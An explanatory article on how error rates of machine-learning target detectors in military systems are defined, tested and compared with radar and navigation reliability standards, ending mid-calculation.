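# Error Rates and Reliability Targets for Machine-Learning Perception in Military Systems

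## What a perception system reports and what “95 percent” can mean

Machine-learning perception systems are programs that find and classify objects in sensor data, such as a tank in an infrared image, a mine in a sonar record, or a small drone in a radar return. Armed forces want them because sensors now collect far more data than people can look through. Like all sensors, these systems miss some objects that are there and report others that are not. The established practice in defence engineering is to state in advance which error rates a mission can tolerate, then test the equipment against them. Specialists disagree about how well this practice carries over to systems that learn from examples. Some treat a learned system as one more imperfect sensor, to which the detection theory of radar applies with small changes. Others hold that its errors are of a different kind, which tests capture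 poorly. Both sides use the same terms for error rates, and "95 percent" can refer to at least four different quantities.

### From sensor to decision

Intelligence analysts use perception systems to screen surveillance video, so that they watch only the stretches in which a vehicle or person appears. On armoured vehicles, aided target recognition marks possible targets on the gunner's display. Clearance teams search for mines and unexploded shells with drones on land and towed sonar at sea. Drone-defence systems have to tell a small quadcopter from a bird, often within seconds. In terminal guidance, the last stretch of a missile's or attack drone's flight, the detector keeps the weapon on its target, and there may be no time for anyone to correct a mistake.

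Ordnance clearance is the easiest of these to follow from start to finish, because many of the documents are public. In *Automated Target Recognition for Rapid Area Detection* (2024), the US Office of Naval Research invited companies to build systems that find unexploded munitions on airfields, where hundreds or thousands may remain after a single engagement. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2024) describes the entry from Draper, a non-profit research laboratory.

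A drone flies eight to ten metres above the runway and films it in colour. Each frame is the raw signal, a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. A learned detector, which is a program whose decision rule is fitted to example data rather than written by an engineer, turns that grid into a set of boxes. Each box has a class label, such as “155 mm shell”, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software reports the boxes that score above a threshold and discards the rest without showing them to the user.

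A trained perception model is hard to inspect. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that computer-vision models can have hundreds of millions of parameters, most of which have no straightforward meaning. Testers therefore judge a detector mainly by its outputs.

The system around the detector determines what happens to a report. On the airfield, the report becomes a mark on a map for a disposal team. The guidebook defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, so a report in such a weapon can lead directly to an attack.

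### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 image tiles. A vehicle stands in 100 of them and the other 900 are empty. With the threshold at 0.5, the results might look like this:

| | Detector reports a vehicle | Detector reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle present | 80 hits | 20 misses |
| No vehicle present | 30 false alarms | 870 correct rejections |

Engineers call this table a confusion matrix, and the usual rates all come out of it. The detection probability, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of real targets that the system reports: 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The false-alarm probability is the share of non-targets that it reports as targets: 30 of 900, or 3.3 percent. Precision is the share of reports that are correct: 80 of 110, or 73 percent. (Precision also depends on how common targets are, so the same detector would score lower on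 a road with fewer vehicles.)

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The detector in this example gets 950 of 1,000 right, so its accuracy is exactly 95 percent even though it misses one vehicle in five. A program that never reported anything would score 90 percent on the same tiles. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) make the same point in a guide to safety arguments written for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. If a phenomenon occurs in 1 percent of cases, a classifier that always answers "no" is 99 percent accurate. The Department of Defense gives its testers a similar warning, using the example of a model that always predicts that no attack is coming and is therefore almost never wrong.

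None of these rates belongs to the detector alone, since all of them move with the threshold. Invented figures for the same 1,000 tiles show the pattern:

| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Detection probability | False-alarm probability | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 120 | 95% | 13.3% | 44% | 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 30 | 80% | 3.3% | 73% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 5 | 60% | 0.6% | 92% | 95.5% |

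With a lower threshold, the detector finds more vehicles but raises more false alarms. Accuracy is highest in the bottom row, where the detector misses 40 percent of the vehicles. Which row is best depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm, and the table does not include that information. Summary scores that combine precision and recall do not resolve the question either. The common F1 score weights precision and recall equally, but the Department of Defense observes that decision makers in most real missions do not.

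Testers usually plot the whole range of thresholds as a receiver operating characteristic curve, with detections on the vertical axis and false alarms on the horizontal. The curve is useful for comparing designs, but a fielded system runs at one point on it, so Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a safety claim should rest on the precision and recall at the chosen threshold, not on an average over the curve. The timing of the choice also matters, because developers who already know the answers can pick the point that looks best. Cazares and Bartel's *Receiver-Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves to Assess Advanced Detection and Classification Technology* reports on ordnance trials that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, helped to score, and marks the threshold that each team committed to in advance. In one trial on land, a cart with electromagnetic sensors classified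 all of the ordnance correctly at its committed threshold, with 234 false alarms, compared with the almost 600 there would have been without the classification step.

Calculating the false-alarm probability requires a count of the non-targets. This is easy with image tiles but may be impossible on open ground or a seabed, because nobody knows how many rocks, anchors and scraps of metal the system could have mistaken for a shell. One workaround is to divide by the number of objects the system picked up, minus the real ordnance, but Cazares and Bartel show that this distorts comparisons. A sensor set to pick up every scrap gets a large denominator and so a low false-alarm probability, while a more selective sensor with the same classifier looks worse. Counting false alarms per unit of area avoids the problem, and the count converts directly into cost, since each alarm means another hole to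 dig or another dive.

The Navy competition used this measure. The Office of Naval Research required bidders to state a known or forecast detection probability, a false-alarm density and a processing time. Its call describes the goal only as a high probability of detection and a low false alarm rate, and refers bidders to a separate package for the criteria. In the data that Palladino and colleagues analysed, the density was the number of false detections divided by the area of runway filmed, about 4,270 square metres per run. Twenty false alarms in one run would be one for every 214 square metres. Draper's team says its published densities are somewhat too high because the drone passed over the same ground more than once, so one piece of debris could be counted twice.

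What counts as a “hit” depends on the scoring rule. In the trials that Cazares and Bartel describe, an alarm is a hit if it falls within a set distance of a real munition. On land that distance is often 20 to 30 centimetres, roughly the width of a shovel. Under water it has to be larger because positions there are less precise.

### Random and systematic error

A confusion matrix counts errors but does not show how they arise. A random error varies from one measurement to the next under the same conditions. A laser rangefinder aimed at a wall one kilometre away may read 1,002 metres, then 999, then 1,001, and the mean of many readings comes close to the true distance. A systematic error recurs whenever the conditions are the same. If the rangefinder has a fixed offset of three metres, the mean of a thousand readings will also be off by three metres.

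Learned detectors make both random and systematic errors. Camera noise can push the score for one truck to 0.52 in one frame and 0.47 in the next, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 reports the truck in the first frame and misses it in the second. A second look helps with random errors like this. Draper's results contain a likely example of systematic error. At a threshold of 0.1, the system correctly labeled 28 percent of the 155 mm artillery shells (about 10 of 36) but 95 percent of the 19 BLU-63 bomblets, which look like silver baseballs. The overall figure of 68 percent for all 410 munitions does not show this gap.

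Palladino and colleagues attribute the trouble with the shells to how they defined the classes. Their system matches images to written descriptions, and a shell has few features to describe beyond its shape and olive colour, which other munitions share. Another photograph of the same shell does not change the description, and averaging the class scores over neighbouring frames improved results only slightly. A small gain is what one would expect if much of the error was systematic, though it does not prove that it was. The Navy's detection probability does not reflect these errors, because a shell mistaken for another munition still counts as a detection.

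### Ninety-five percent of what?

The four uses of “95 percent” are easiest to tell apart by asking what the figure is a share of.

| Use | A correct sentence | What the 95 percent is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Required rate | “The detector shall report at least 95 percent of stationary trucks within two kilometres in daylight.” | Real targets (or all inputs, if the requirement is for accuracy) |
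| Confidence level of a test | “The trial shows, at a 95 percent confidence level, a detection probability of at least 80 percent.” | Repetitions of the whole trial, in which the bound so obtained would be true |
| Error bound | “The receiver's horizontal error is 2.2 metres or less in 95 percent of readings.” | Measurements |
| Confidence score | “The detector gave the box around the second truck a score of 0.95.” | Nothing countable, since the score belongs to a single output |

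A required rate is incomplete without a stated denominator. In the invented example above, a salesman could call the detector “95 percent” at a threshold of 0.3, where it finds 95 percent of the vehicles. He could also call it “95 percent” at 0.5, where 95 percent of its answers are right but it finds only 80 percent of the vehicles.

The error bound comes from navigation, where it is the normal way to state performance. The US government page *GPS Accuracy* cites aviation data from April to June 2016 in which 95 percent of horizontal errors were at or below 2.168 metres. Inventek Systems' *GPS accuracy measures* (2006), a supplier's data sheet, defines circular error probable as the radius of the circle that contains 50 percent of position fixes, and R95 as the radius that contains 95 percent. If the errors follow a bell curve with equal spread in every direction, the R95 circle is about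 2.1 times as wide as the 50 percent circle, so “accurate to one metre” without a percentage can describe two quite different receivers. A bound like this only works for errors that can be measured. The Navy's bidders could state one for the position of a shell on the map, but not for a shell that the system never reported, because there would be no reported position to compare with the true one.

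The most damaging confusion is between the confidence level of a test and the detection probability. The trial in the table shows a detection probability of at least 80 percent at a 95 percent confidence level. If a briefing shortens this to “validated at 95 percent”, a commander who expects 40 enemy vehicles will plan for two misses, when the trial is equally consistent with an average of eight. The confidence level describes how trustworthy the testing procedure is, and test results for a detector of any quality can be reported at 95 percent confidence. In an underwater trial that Cazares and Bartel report, a sonar system found seven of nine munitions, or 78 percent. Their method for calculating 95 percent confidence intervals gives a range of about 40 to 97 percent for this result. A reader who saw only the top of that range and the words “95 percent confidence” could think the detector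 was excellent, even though the evidence barely rules out a poor one.

Official documents sometimes describe one meaning of “95 percent” in the wording of another. *GPS Accuracy* gives a worst-case range accuracy of 7.8 metres “at a 95% confidence level”, although the figure is a bound on errors. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, treats such figures as bounds when it checks them. Its *SPS PAN Report 131* verifies the position accuracy standards by calculating 95 percent error values over 24 hours. The loose phrase does little harm in navigation because readers know the convention. Detector specifications have no such convention, and a specification may legitimately use the number twice with different meanings, as in “at least 95 percent of targets, shown at a 95 percent confidence level”.

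Confidence scores also mislead because they look like probabilities. An operator who sees 0.95 beside a box will tend to assume that such boxes are right 95 percent of the time. Bloomfield and colleagues explain why this can be wrong, using YOLO, a widely used object detector. Its score combines the probability that the box contains an object with how well the box overlaps the object's true outline. A score of 0.5 can mean a 50 percent chance that a perfectly drawn box contains an object, or certainty that a badly drawn box does. In another design they review, the network learns to produce a confidence value during training, and changing the training settings rescales that value, so scores of 0.95 from models trained with different settings are not comparable. The usefulness of a score depends on its calibration, which is how closely scores match the frequency of correct outputs. If only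 70 percent of reports with scores of 0.95 or more are correct, an operator who set the threshold there to keep wrong reports to 5 percent will get 30 percent instead.

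## The case for treating a learned detector as another imperfect sensor

Armed forces have never had a sensor that was always right. Radar crews get echoes from rain and waves, sonar crews mistake wrecks and whales for submarines, and navigators work with positions that are some metres off. The equipment is still useful because engineers can state how often it errs and under what conditions, and commanders plan around the figure. Those who see a learned detector as another imperfect sensor want it treated the same way, and they care much less about how it works inside than about how often it is wrong. They say the buyer should specify its detection and false-alarm probabilities, test it against them, back it up with other sensors where one is not enough, and check it again whenever its software or surroundings change.

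Bloomfield and colleagues come close to this position in their guide to safety arguments. The learned component in their template argument is a sensor. Confidence in it comes from real and simulated trials and from the record of its development. A separate safety monitor checks the environment and the component's health and behaviour. Another part of the argument covers changes over the system's life, much as a maintenance plan would. They ask engineers to write down “defeaters”, reasons why each claim might be false, rather than assume that good trial results are enough.

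Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, includes a similar comparison for commanders. Infrared satellite feeds contain no colour information, and GPS never fixes a position to the millimetre, so anyone who uses them has to allow for these limits. Under the journal's recommendation, commanders would allow for gaps in training data as well.

Machine-learning engineers already use the vocabulary of radar. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) traces the terms "false alarm" and "missed detection" to radar theory, and notes that the receiver operating characteristic curve has since spread to medicine and machine learning. It is harder to say whether the mathematics behind these terms also applies to machine learning, since that depends on its assumptions.

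### The price of a detection probability

A radar receiver produces a fluctuating signal even when nothing is in front of it, because heat keeps the electrons in its circuits moving at random. An engineer can calculate the average power of this noise from the receiver's bandwidth and build quality. Physics also supplies the shape of the fluctuations. In a simple receiver the noise amplitude follows a known curve, the Rayleigh distribution, and the probability that noise alone exceeds a threshold T is

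P(false alarm) = exp(−T² / 2σ²)

where σ measures the noise level. Setting this to one in a million and solving for T gives a threshold of about 5.26σ. One in a million sounds rare, but a receiver with a bandwidth of one megahertz makes roughly a million independent comparisons every second, so it would raise about one false alarm per second. Raising the threshold by 8 percent, to 5.68σ, cuts that to one every ten seconds.

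The higher threshold also rejects more real echoes. How many depends on the signal-to-noise ratio S, which is the average power of the echo divided by the power of the noise, and on how steady the echo is. An aircraft reflects from its nose, wings and engine intakes at once, and these reflections reinforce or cancel one another depending on the exact viewing angle. In the 1950s Peter Swerling, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, proposed a set of statistical models for such targets. In his case 1 the echo stays constant during one sweep of the antenna and takes a new random strength on the next. For a single pulse, the echo and the noise together then follow the same kind of curve as the noise alone, with average power 1 + S times as large. Putting that larger power into the formula gives

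P(detection) = P(false alarm)^(1/(1+S))

This formula gives the signal-to-noise ratio needed for any detection probability when the false-alarm probability is held at one in a million. Engineers express the ratio in decibels, where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten. The last column below converts the ratio into distance for a radar that detects a given aircraft half the time at 100 kilometres. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so a target at half the range returns an echo sixteen times as strong.

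| Detection probability | Signal-to-noise ratio needed | In decibels | Range at which the radar achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 12.8 | 100 km |
| 80% | 61 | 17.8 | 75 km |
| 90% | 130 | 21.1 | 62 km |
| 95% | 268 | 24.3 | 52 km |
| 99% | 1,374 | 31.4 | 34 km |

Raising the probability of detection from 50 to 95 percent takes about fourteen times the signal. The designer can get it from a stronger transmitter, a larger antenna or a longer look at each patch of sky, or can accept that the radar reaches 95 percent at only about half the distance. Going from 95 to 99 percent requires a further fivefold increase in signal. So 95 percent is a design choice, and a commander who needs early warning may reasonably prefer a 50 percent chance of detection at 100 kilometres to a 95 percent chance at about 50.

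USAFA's *Detection Theory*, a reading for cadets at the US Air Force Academy, calls every detection "a thresholded coin flip" and describes the operating curve as the tool that turns a commander's preference into an engineering requirement. Its standard example is a 90 percent chance of detection with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. The course notes *matched filter* also give these figures as typical for a radar. Meeting them takes a signal-to-noise ratio of about 13 decibels for a steady target and about 21 for a Swerling 1 target, whose echo varies from sweep to sweep. The extra 8 decibels, a factor of more than six in power, cover the sweeps on which the aircraft reflects badly. The reading also shows how longer observation extends range. Adding 100 pulses with their phases aligned gains 20 decibels, which multiplies the range by about 3.2.

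Radar engineers who use Swerling's model treat the strength of an aircraft's echo as random because they cannot predict the aircraft's angle, even though the same aircraft at the same angle and frequency returns the same echo every time. A trained network likewise gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, but supporters of the sensor view argue that its errors can also be treated as random because nobody can predict exactly which images it will receive.

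### When the background changes

With a fixed threshold, a radar's false-alarm probability is very sensitive to the noise level. If the background power doubles, because the wind has risen over the sea or the antenna has turned towards a rainstorm, a false-alarm probability of one in a million rises to one in a thousand. The radar would flood its operators with false targets whenever the weather worsened.

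The usual remedy is a constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) processor, which moves the threshold with the background. For each small patch of range it tests, the cell-averaging version averages the power in the patches on either side and multiplies that average by a fixed factor to get the threshold. TU Berlin's *Detection Theory for Radar* dates the first analysis of this scheme to Finn and Johnson in 1968. If the average noise power were known exactly, a false-alarm rate of one in a million would need a threshold 13.8 times as high. When the processor estimates the noise from only 24 neighbouring patches, the factor rises to 18.7, about 1.3 decibels more, to allow for estimates that are too low. This makes the radar slightly less sensitive but keeps its false-alarm rate constant as the noise level changes.

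Averaging goes wrong when the neighbouring patches differ from the one under test. A second aircraft nearby raises the average and therefore the threshold, which can hide the first aircraft. Rohling, in *Radar CFAR Thresholding in Clutter and Multiple Target Situations*, proposed sorting the neighbouring values by size and using only one of them. A couple of strong echoes at the top of the list barely affect that value. When a coastal radar looks for ships, some parts of its picture contain mainly sea echoes and others mainly outside radio noise. Hinz et al. (2012), in *Presegmentation based adaptive CFAR detection for HFSWR*, argue that one setting for the whole picture is likely to give either many false alarms or poor detection, so they divide the picture into regions and adapt the processing to each.

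According to Levanon's *Radar Principles*, a constant false-alarm processor requires a target false-alarm rate, a local estimate of the interference, and an assumed probability distribution for that interference. If the assumed distribution is wrong, the actual rate will differ from the target, sometimes by a large amount. Sea clutter, the radar echo from the sea, is a standard example. Small ripples make the echo fluctuate rapidly, much like receiver noise, but the swell underneath makes some patches of water far more reflective than others. Watts, Baker and Ward, in *Maritime surveillance radar detection performance prediction in sea clutter*, model sea clutter with the K-distribution, which multiplies the two effects. This distribution has a heavier tail than that of receiver noise, so very strong returns are more common.

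In a moderately spiky sea, where the reflectivity of the patches follows an exponential distribution, a threshold set for one false alarm in a million in receiver noise of the same average power gives about one in 470. That is about 2,000 times the specified rate, from a radar in perfect working order. *Detection of Low Radar Cross Section (RCS) Targets in Sea Clutter Environments* (Djaka, Mahanani and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which heavy-tailed clutter still badly degraded conventional cell averaging, particularly when the target's echo was weak compared with the clutter.

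This history gives some support to the sensor view. Conventional radar did not fit its own textbook model at sea, and engineers responded with better statistics. Watts and colleagues predict the performance of a cell-averaging radar from recorded clutter, so measured data supply part of what theory supplies for receiver noise. Predicting a learned detector's performance depends almost entirely on measured data. The K-distribution has two identifiable physical causes and few parameters to fit, but no comparable formula gives the scores that a neural network will assign to the sheds, rocks and burnt-out cars it might mistake for a tank.

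### Errors that averaging does not remove

Conventional sensors also depart from the noise model in ways other than clutter. A radar signal can reach a low-flying aircraft both directly and by reflection from the sea, and at certain heights and ranges the two signals cancel. The aircraft then fades from the display until the geometry changes, however many pulses the radar sends. GPS receivers suffer a similar effect, called multipath error, when signals bounce off buildings.

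Inertial navigation, which works out position from measured acceleration, gives the clearest example of drift. An accelerometer with a constant error of one ten-thousandth of gravity puts the calculated position about 1.8 metres off after one minute and about 170 metres off after ten. As with the rangefinder's fixed offset, taking more readings does not reduce the error. Engineers deal with such faults by calibrating the instrument, limiting how long it runs without correction, and comparing it with a source that fails differently, such as satellite navigation. Conventional sensors therefore make systematic errors as well as random ones, and the case for treating a learned detector as another sensor depends only on engineers being able to find the systematic errors and limit the damage.

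Aviation provides an example of such a limit in a specification. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets flight standards, has separate accuracy and integrity requirements for satellite-guided precision approaches. For accuracy, the horizontal error must be no more than 16 metres in 95 percent of cases. Integrity concerns large errors that the crew does not know about. The standard sets a horizontal alert limit of 40 metres, and the system must warn the crew within six seconds when it can no longer be trusted. The probability that it fails to do so may not exceed two in ten million per approach.

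If position errors were pure noise, following a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, a system that just met the 16-metre bound would have an error above 40 metres only about once in 135 million readings. It would easily meet the integrity requirement. That requirement is meant to control errors that don't follow the bell curve, such as those from a faulty satellite clock that shifts every position in the same direction. One such fault a year would barely change the accuracy figure, but it could cause an aircraft to crash on approach.

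A detector specification modelled on navigation would therefore need a second number beside its 95 percent. It might require the detector to find at least 95 percent of targets and make no more than one unflagged gross error in a given number of missions. This requirement is much harder to check in service than to write. A satellite receiver that receives signals from more satellites than it needs can calculate its position from different subsets and raise an alarm when the results disagree. A camera that has missed a vehicle has no spare measurement to check against. The safety monitor that Bloomfield and colleagues place beside the learned sensor would have to supply the warning, which it can do only if it detects conditions that the detector handles badly.

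### A learned detector as a random process

Engineers in civil aerospace have begun to write learned components into their requirements as sensors. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) includes an industrial case in which conventional and learned sensors help an aircraft taxi, take off and land. A selection component combines their estimates into one output. One requirement is that, when something enters the runway during automatic take-off, this output must detect it at the next time step with a probability above 0.99, whichever type of sensor supplied the output.

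Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives the performance that a learned detector needs, using the example of a camera system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a “No Entry” sign. Aviation engineers normally assign failure probabilities to hardware, which fails at measurable rates, and rely on disciplined development to keep errors out of software. Pai assigns the learned detector a failure probability too, acknowledging that this departs from convention.

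The justification follows the reasoning in Swerling's case. The network is deterministic, so it gives the same right or wrong answer each time it processes a particular image. But images occur with certain frequencies in service, and Pai defines the failure probability as the total frequency of the images that the network gets wrong. If 2 percent of the images it receives show signs in low sun, and it misses the signs in only those images, its failure probability is 0.02. The definition is sound, but it ties the number to a particular mix of images. On an airfield where 10 percent of images show signs in low sun, the same network would fail five times as often without any change in its code.

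Pai then derives the requirement for a single image from the requirement for the aircraft. An earlier safety assessment allowed the system four missed signs in 10,000 flights. With an average of two signs per flight, the limit for each sign is two in 10,000, or one in 5,000. The camera supplies twelve images before the aircraft must brake, and the software confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of them. Pai sets the required detection probability for each image at 0.9. If each image has an independent 10 percent chance of a miss, the probability of seven or more misses in twelve is about one in 20,000, a quarter of the limit.

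This result is attractive because ordinary detectors can reach a recall of 0.9, and the system built on such a detector misses very few signs. But it depends heavily on the detection attempts being separate, meaning that their errors are independent. In the extreme case where a sign missed once is missed all twelve times, the system fails on one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai concedes that successive video frames resemble one another and that the network's errors on them are not independent. On this account, independence can be assumed when setting the requirement but not when verifying it. Verification therefore requires tests of whole image sequences, since a detector can reach 0.9 on single images and still exceed the limit on missed signs.

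Radar engineers also have to account for errors that persist from one measurement to the next. Swerling's first two target models differ only in whether the echo changes from sweep to sweep or from pulse to pulse, and a designer has to decide which model fits the target before adding up pulses. Treating a learned detector as a sensor can therefore account for persistent errors, provided that someone measures how long they last.

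A single failure probability is also too coarse for most uses, because detectors, like radars, do worse at long range or in poor light. *CODEI* (2025), a method for choosing a mobile robot's sensors and software, describes each combination of sensor and software by its rates of misses and false detections under given conditions. The rates come from running trained detectors on real driving data and sorting the results by distance, orientation, object size, speed and light. Each rate has a confidence interval, so a designer can compare two cameras, or a camera and a laser scanner, much as a radar engineer compares two receivers.

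Some military simulations model sensors less carefully. *Active Inference for an Intelligent Agent in Autonomous Reconnaissance Missions* (2025) models what it calls an intelligent image sensor for scouting the ground. The simulated sensor detects every target, never reports one that is not there, and assigns the right class with a probability of 0.7. These simplifications are reasonable for a study of route planning. But anyone who used the model to predict losses in a real operation would be assuming a detection probability of 100 percent and a false-alarm probability of zero, a combination found in no row of the radar table.

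### Conservative perception models

The best technical work on this side of the debate is designed to avoid that kind of optimism. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) look for a way to replace a neural network with a simple random process without making the whole system look safer than it is. Their test case is a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes lightly or fully depending on its speed and distance. If the detector does not report the obstacle, the car does not brake. To count as safe, the car must stop more than five metres short of the obstacle.

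Equations describe the car and its brakes well, but the detector is harder to model. Cleaveland and colleagues replace it with a table. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and count how often the detector reported the obstacle in each. Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector reported the obstacle in 800 of 1,000 images taken between 30 and 35 metres. In earlier methods, the table entry would be 80 percent. But 1,000 images are not enough to determine the true rate exactly, so Cleaveland and colleagues use a range instead. They calculate it as a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard interval for proportions. If the trials are independent, a 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95 percent of the time.

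The more bins a table has, the more likely it is that at least one of its ranges is wrong. For 95 percent confidence in the whole table, the method divides the permitted 5 percent of error equally among the bins. With 40 bins, each range must hold at 99.875 percent confidence, and the range around the example's 80 percent estimate is roughly 76 to 84 percent.

A further correction accounts for differences within a bin. The detector presumably does better at 30 metres than at 35, but the count of 800 gives only the average. The researchers therefore use all the data to fit a logistic regression, a smooth curve that estimates detection probability from distance, and measure how much that probability changes across each bin. If it changes by five percentage points between 30 and 35 metres, they widen the range by five points at each end, to 71–89 percent. Narrow bins need less widening, but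 they contain fewer images and so start with wider ranges.

A program called a model checker then combines the table with the equations for the car and calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of a safe stop that the ranges allow. If the table is right, the true probability lies between the two.

Cleaveland and colleagues first tried this on an artificial detector whose true performance they knew, with a detection probability of about 18 percent at 50 metres and 92 percent at 10 metres. They then used CARLA, a driving simulator, with YOLO11, a recent YOLO object detector, and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They built the table from 181,000 results collected in 500 runs at a steady six metres per second. They then measured the braking system's actual performance in another 500 runs, starting 50 metres from the Prius at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them, or 66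 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 62 to 70 percent.

The braking system was bad, but the experiment tested the prediction. The table below shows whether the observed result in the YOLO11 trial fell within the predicted range.

| How the detector was modelled | Did the prediction contain the observed result? |
|---|---|
| A single measured rate for each bin | Never |
| Confidence intervals without widening | Only with narrow bins |
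| The fitted curve and its own confidence interval | Not with narrow bins |
| Confidence intervals with widening | At every bin width tried |

The fitted curve had worked almost perfectly with the artificial detector, whose true performance followed exactly that type of curve. With a real network it became unreliable, much as a radar threshold does when the clutter doesn't follow the assumed distribution. The full method remained reliable in both trials but gave vague answers. With wide bins, the predicted range for a safe stop was broad, and a buyer who needs to know whether a system fails in 10 or 40 percent of cases may learn little from it.

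The proof behind the method also assumes that the fitted curve changes across each bin at least as much as the detector's true performance does. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this largely held in their two cases and leave the theory for later. The confidence interval is calculated as if the 181,000 results were independent trials, but they come from only 500 approaches, about 360 per approach, and neighbouring frames look much alike. In the model, detection is also a new random draw at every moment, whereas a real detector that cannot make out a car against a low sun may miss it for the whole approach.

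The experiment nevertheless supports an important part of the sensor view: a learned detector can be modelled as a random process inside a verified system, and the prediction can hold if the numbers are conservative enough. But the experiment tested only one obstacle in one simulator, with distance as the only condition in the table. A military detector would also need bins for target type, viewing angle, weather, camouflage and background. Five such conditions with ten bins each make 100,000 combinations, each needing its own images. A radar engineer can calculate most of the equivalent table, because the effect of distance on an echo follows from physics. For a neural network, every cell has to come from data, and some conditions will not be in the table at all. The detector will still return an answer in those conditions. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications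 for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) points out that a learned model makes a prediction even for inputs far from anything in its training data.

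## The case that learned detectors fail in a different way

A learned detector is a mathematical function that produces an output for every input, even in unfamiliar conditions. Training sets the function's adjustable numbers, its parameters, so that its outputs match a finite set of examples. Stadelmann and colleagues, writing mainly for military readers without technical training, illustrate this by fitting a smooth curve to eleven points from the parabola y = x², some of them slightly off because of measurement error. The fitted curve almost coincides with the parabola where the points are close together, but departs from it in the wide gap between the eighth and ninth points, where there are no examples to constrain it.

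### Between the examples

A smaller case with exact numbers shows how far a curve can stray. Take five points on the same parabola, at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. Any function of the form

f(x) = x² + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 10)

passes through all five, whatever the value of c, because the second term is zero at each of them. Two such functions give these values:

| x | True value | c = 0.01 | c = −0.01 |
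|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.20 | 2.30 |
| 7 | 49 | 23.8 | 74.2 |
| 20 | 400 | 12,028 | −11,228 |

Both functions fit every example perfectly. Between 0 and 3, where the examples are dense, both are off by less than 0.1. At 7, one is about 25 too high and the other about 25 too low, and beyond the last example both give absurd values. A developer who tested them at a hundred more points between 0 and 3 would find no reason to distrust either.

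Real networks rarely swing this wildly, because their design and training tend to favour smoother functions. Stadelmann and colleagues call this kind of built-in preference inductive bias, and accept that no system can learn without it. But it comes from the engineers' choices and isn't guaranteed to suit tanks and trees. Gaps between training examples are also harder to find in image data. A graph clearly shows that there is no example near 7, but an image has thousands or millions of pixel values instead of a single x.

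Kuntz gives a military example in *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). An army trains a detector on photographs of Russian exercises, all taken in winter, when the trees are bare. The invasion comes in spring, when the trees have leaves, and the tanks are better camouflaged. Both changes make the new images differ from the training photographs, possibly enough to make the detector useless for targeting.

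A detector can also learn the wrong rule from plentiful examples. Suppose the army's photographs without tanks came mostly from summer. The detector could then reduce its errors in training by relying on bare branches instead of tanks, and a test on photographs from the same collection would not expose the mistake. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of US scientists and engineers, traces this weakness to the lack of a written specification like the one that defines what a conventional component must do. A learned component has only its training examples, which in this case do not rule out relying on branches.

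Training usually minimises the average error, so rare conditions have little influence on it. *Help Wanted*, a later CSIS article by Kuntz, points out that a training set is least likely to cover unusual and dangerous situations well. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the National Academies committee, says that machine-learning researchers have generally worked on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

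### What “stochastic” means

A trained detector in service is normally deterministic, meaning that the same input produces the same output, apart from tiny rounding differences between processors. The word “stochastic”, which means governed by chance, can therefore mislead readers of Stadelmann and colleagues' paper, where it appears in the title. The model is probabilistic only in that engineers fitted it to statistics and can read its output as the probability of a class. A mortality table also contains probabilities, and it gives the same figure at every lookup.

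Training usually involves chance. The program starts from random parameter values and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data can produce different detectors. Like the two functions with c = 0.01 and c = −0.01, the detectors may agree on nearly all the test images and disagree on strange ones. Once the engineers choose one detector and freeze it, this source of randomness is gone.

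Many language models can give two different answers to the same question. Micah Musser, an analyst at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the program gives every word it knows a likelihood score, then picks one of the likelier words “somewhat at random”. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, distinguishes this inconsistency from inaccuracy. He reports the argument of Mary Cummings, a defence analyst, that generative AI suffers from both and should have no part in controlling weapons. A frozen detector avoids the inconsistency but can still be wrong.

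Kuntz also calls generative AI "stochastic", in a slightly different sense. She means that some of its answers are wrong and nobody can predict precisely how many. She therefore advises the Department of Defense to keep generative AI out of sensing and firing networks for now. These networks identify targets, assign weapons to them and launch the weapons. She would allow it as an aid to intelligence analysts who know the risk. Her advice does not extend to every learned detector. She discusses image classifiers trained on labelled photographs separately, and traces their errors mainly to the data.

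Noise in a radar receiver is random, but the false-alarm formula still works because the noise follows a known distribution. A learned detector's error rate depends on both the model and the population of images it meets, as Pai's runway signs in low sun showed, and the test may omit part of that population.

A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a test finds a detection probability of 95 percent, and the tested conditions cover 90 percent of the targets the detector will meet in service. If d is its detection probability in the other 10 percent, then

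P(detection) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × d

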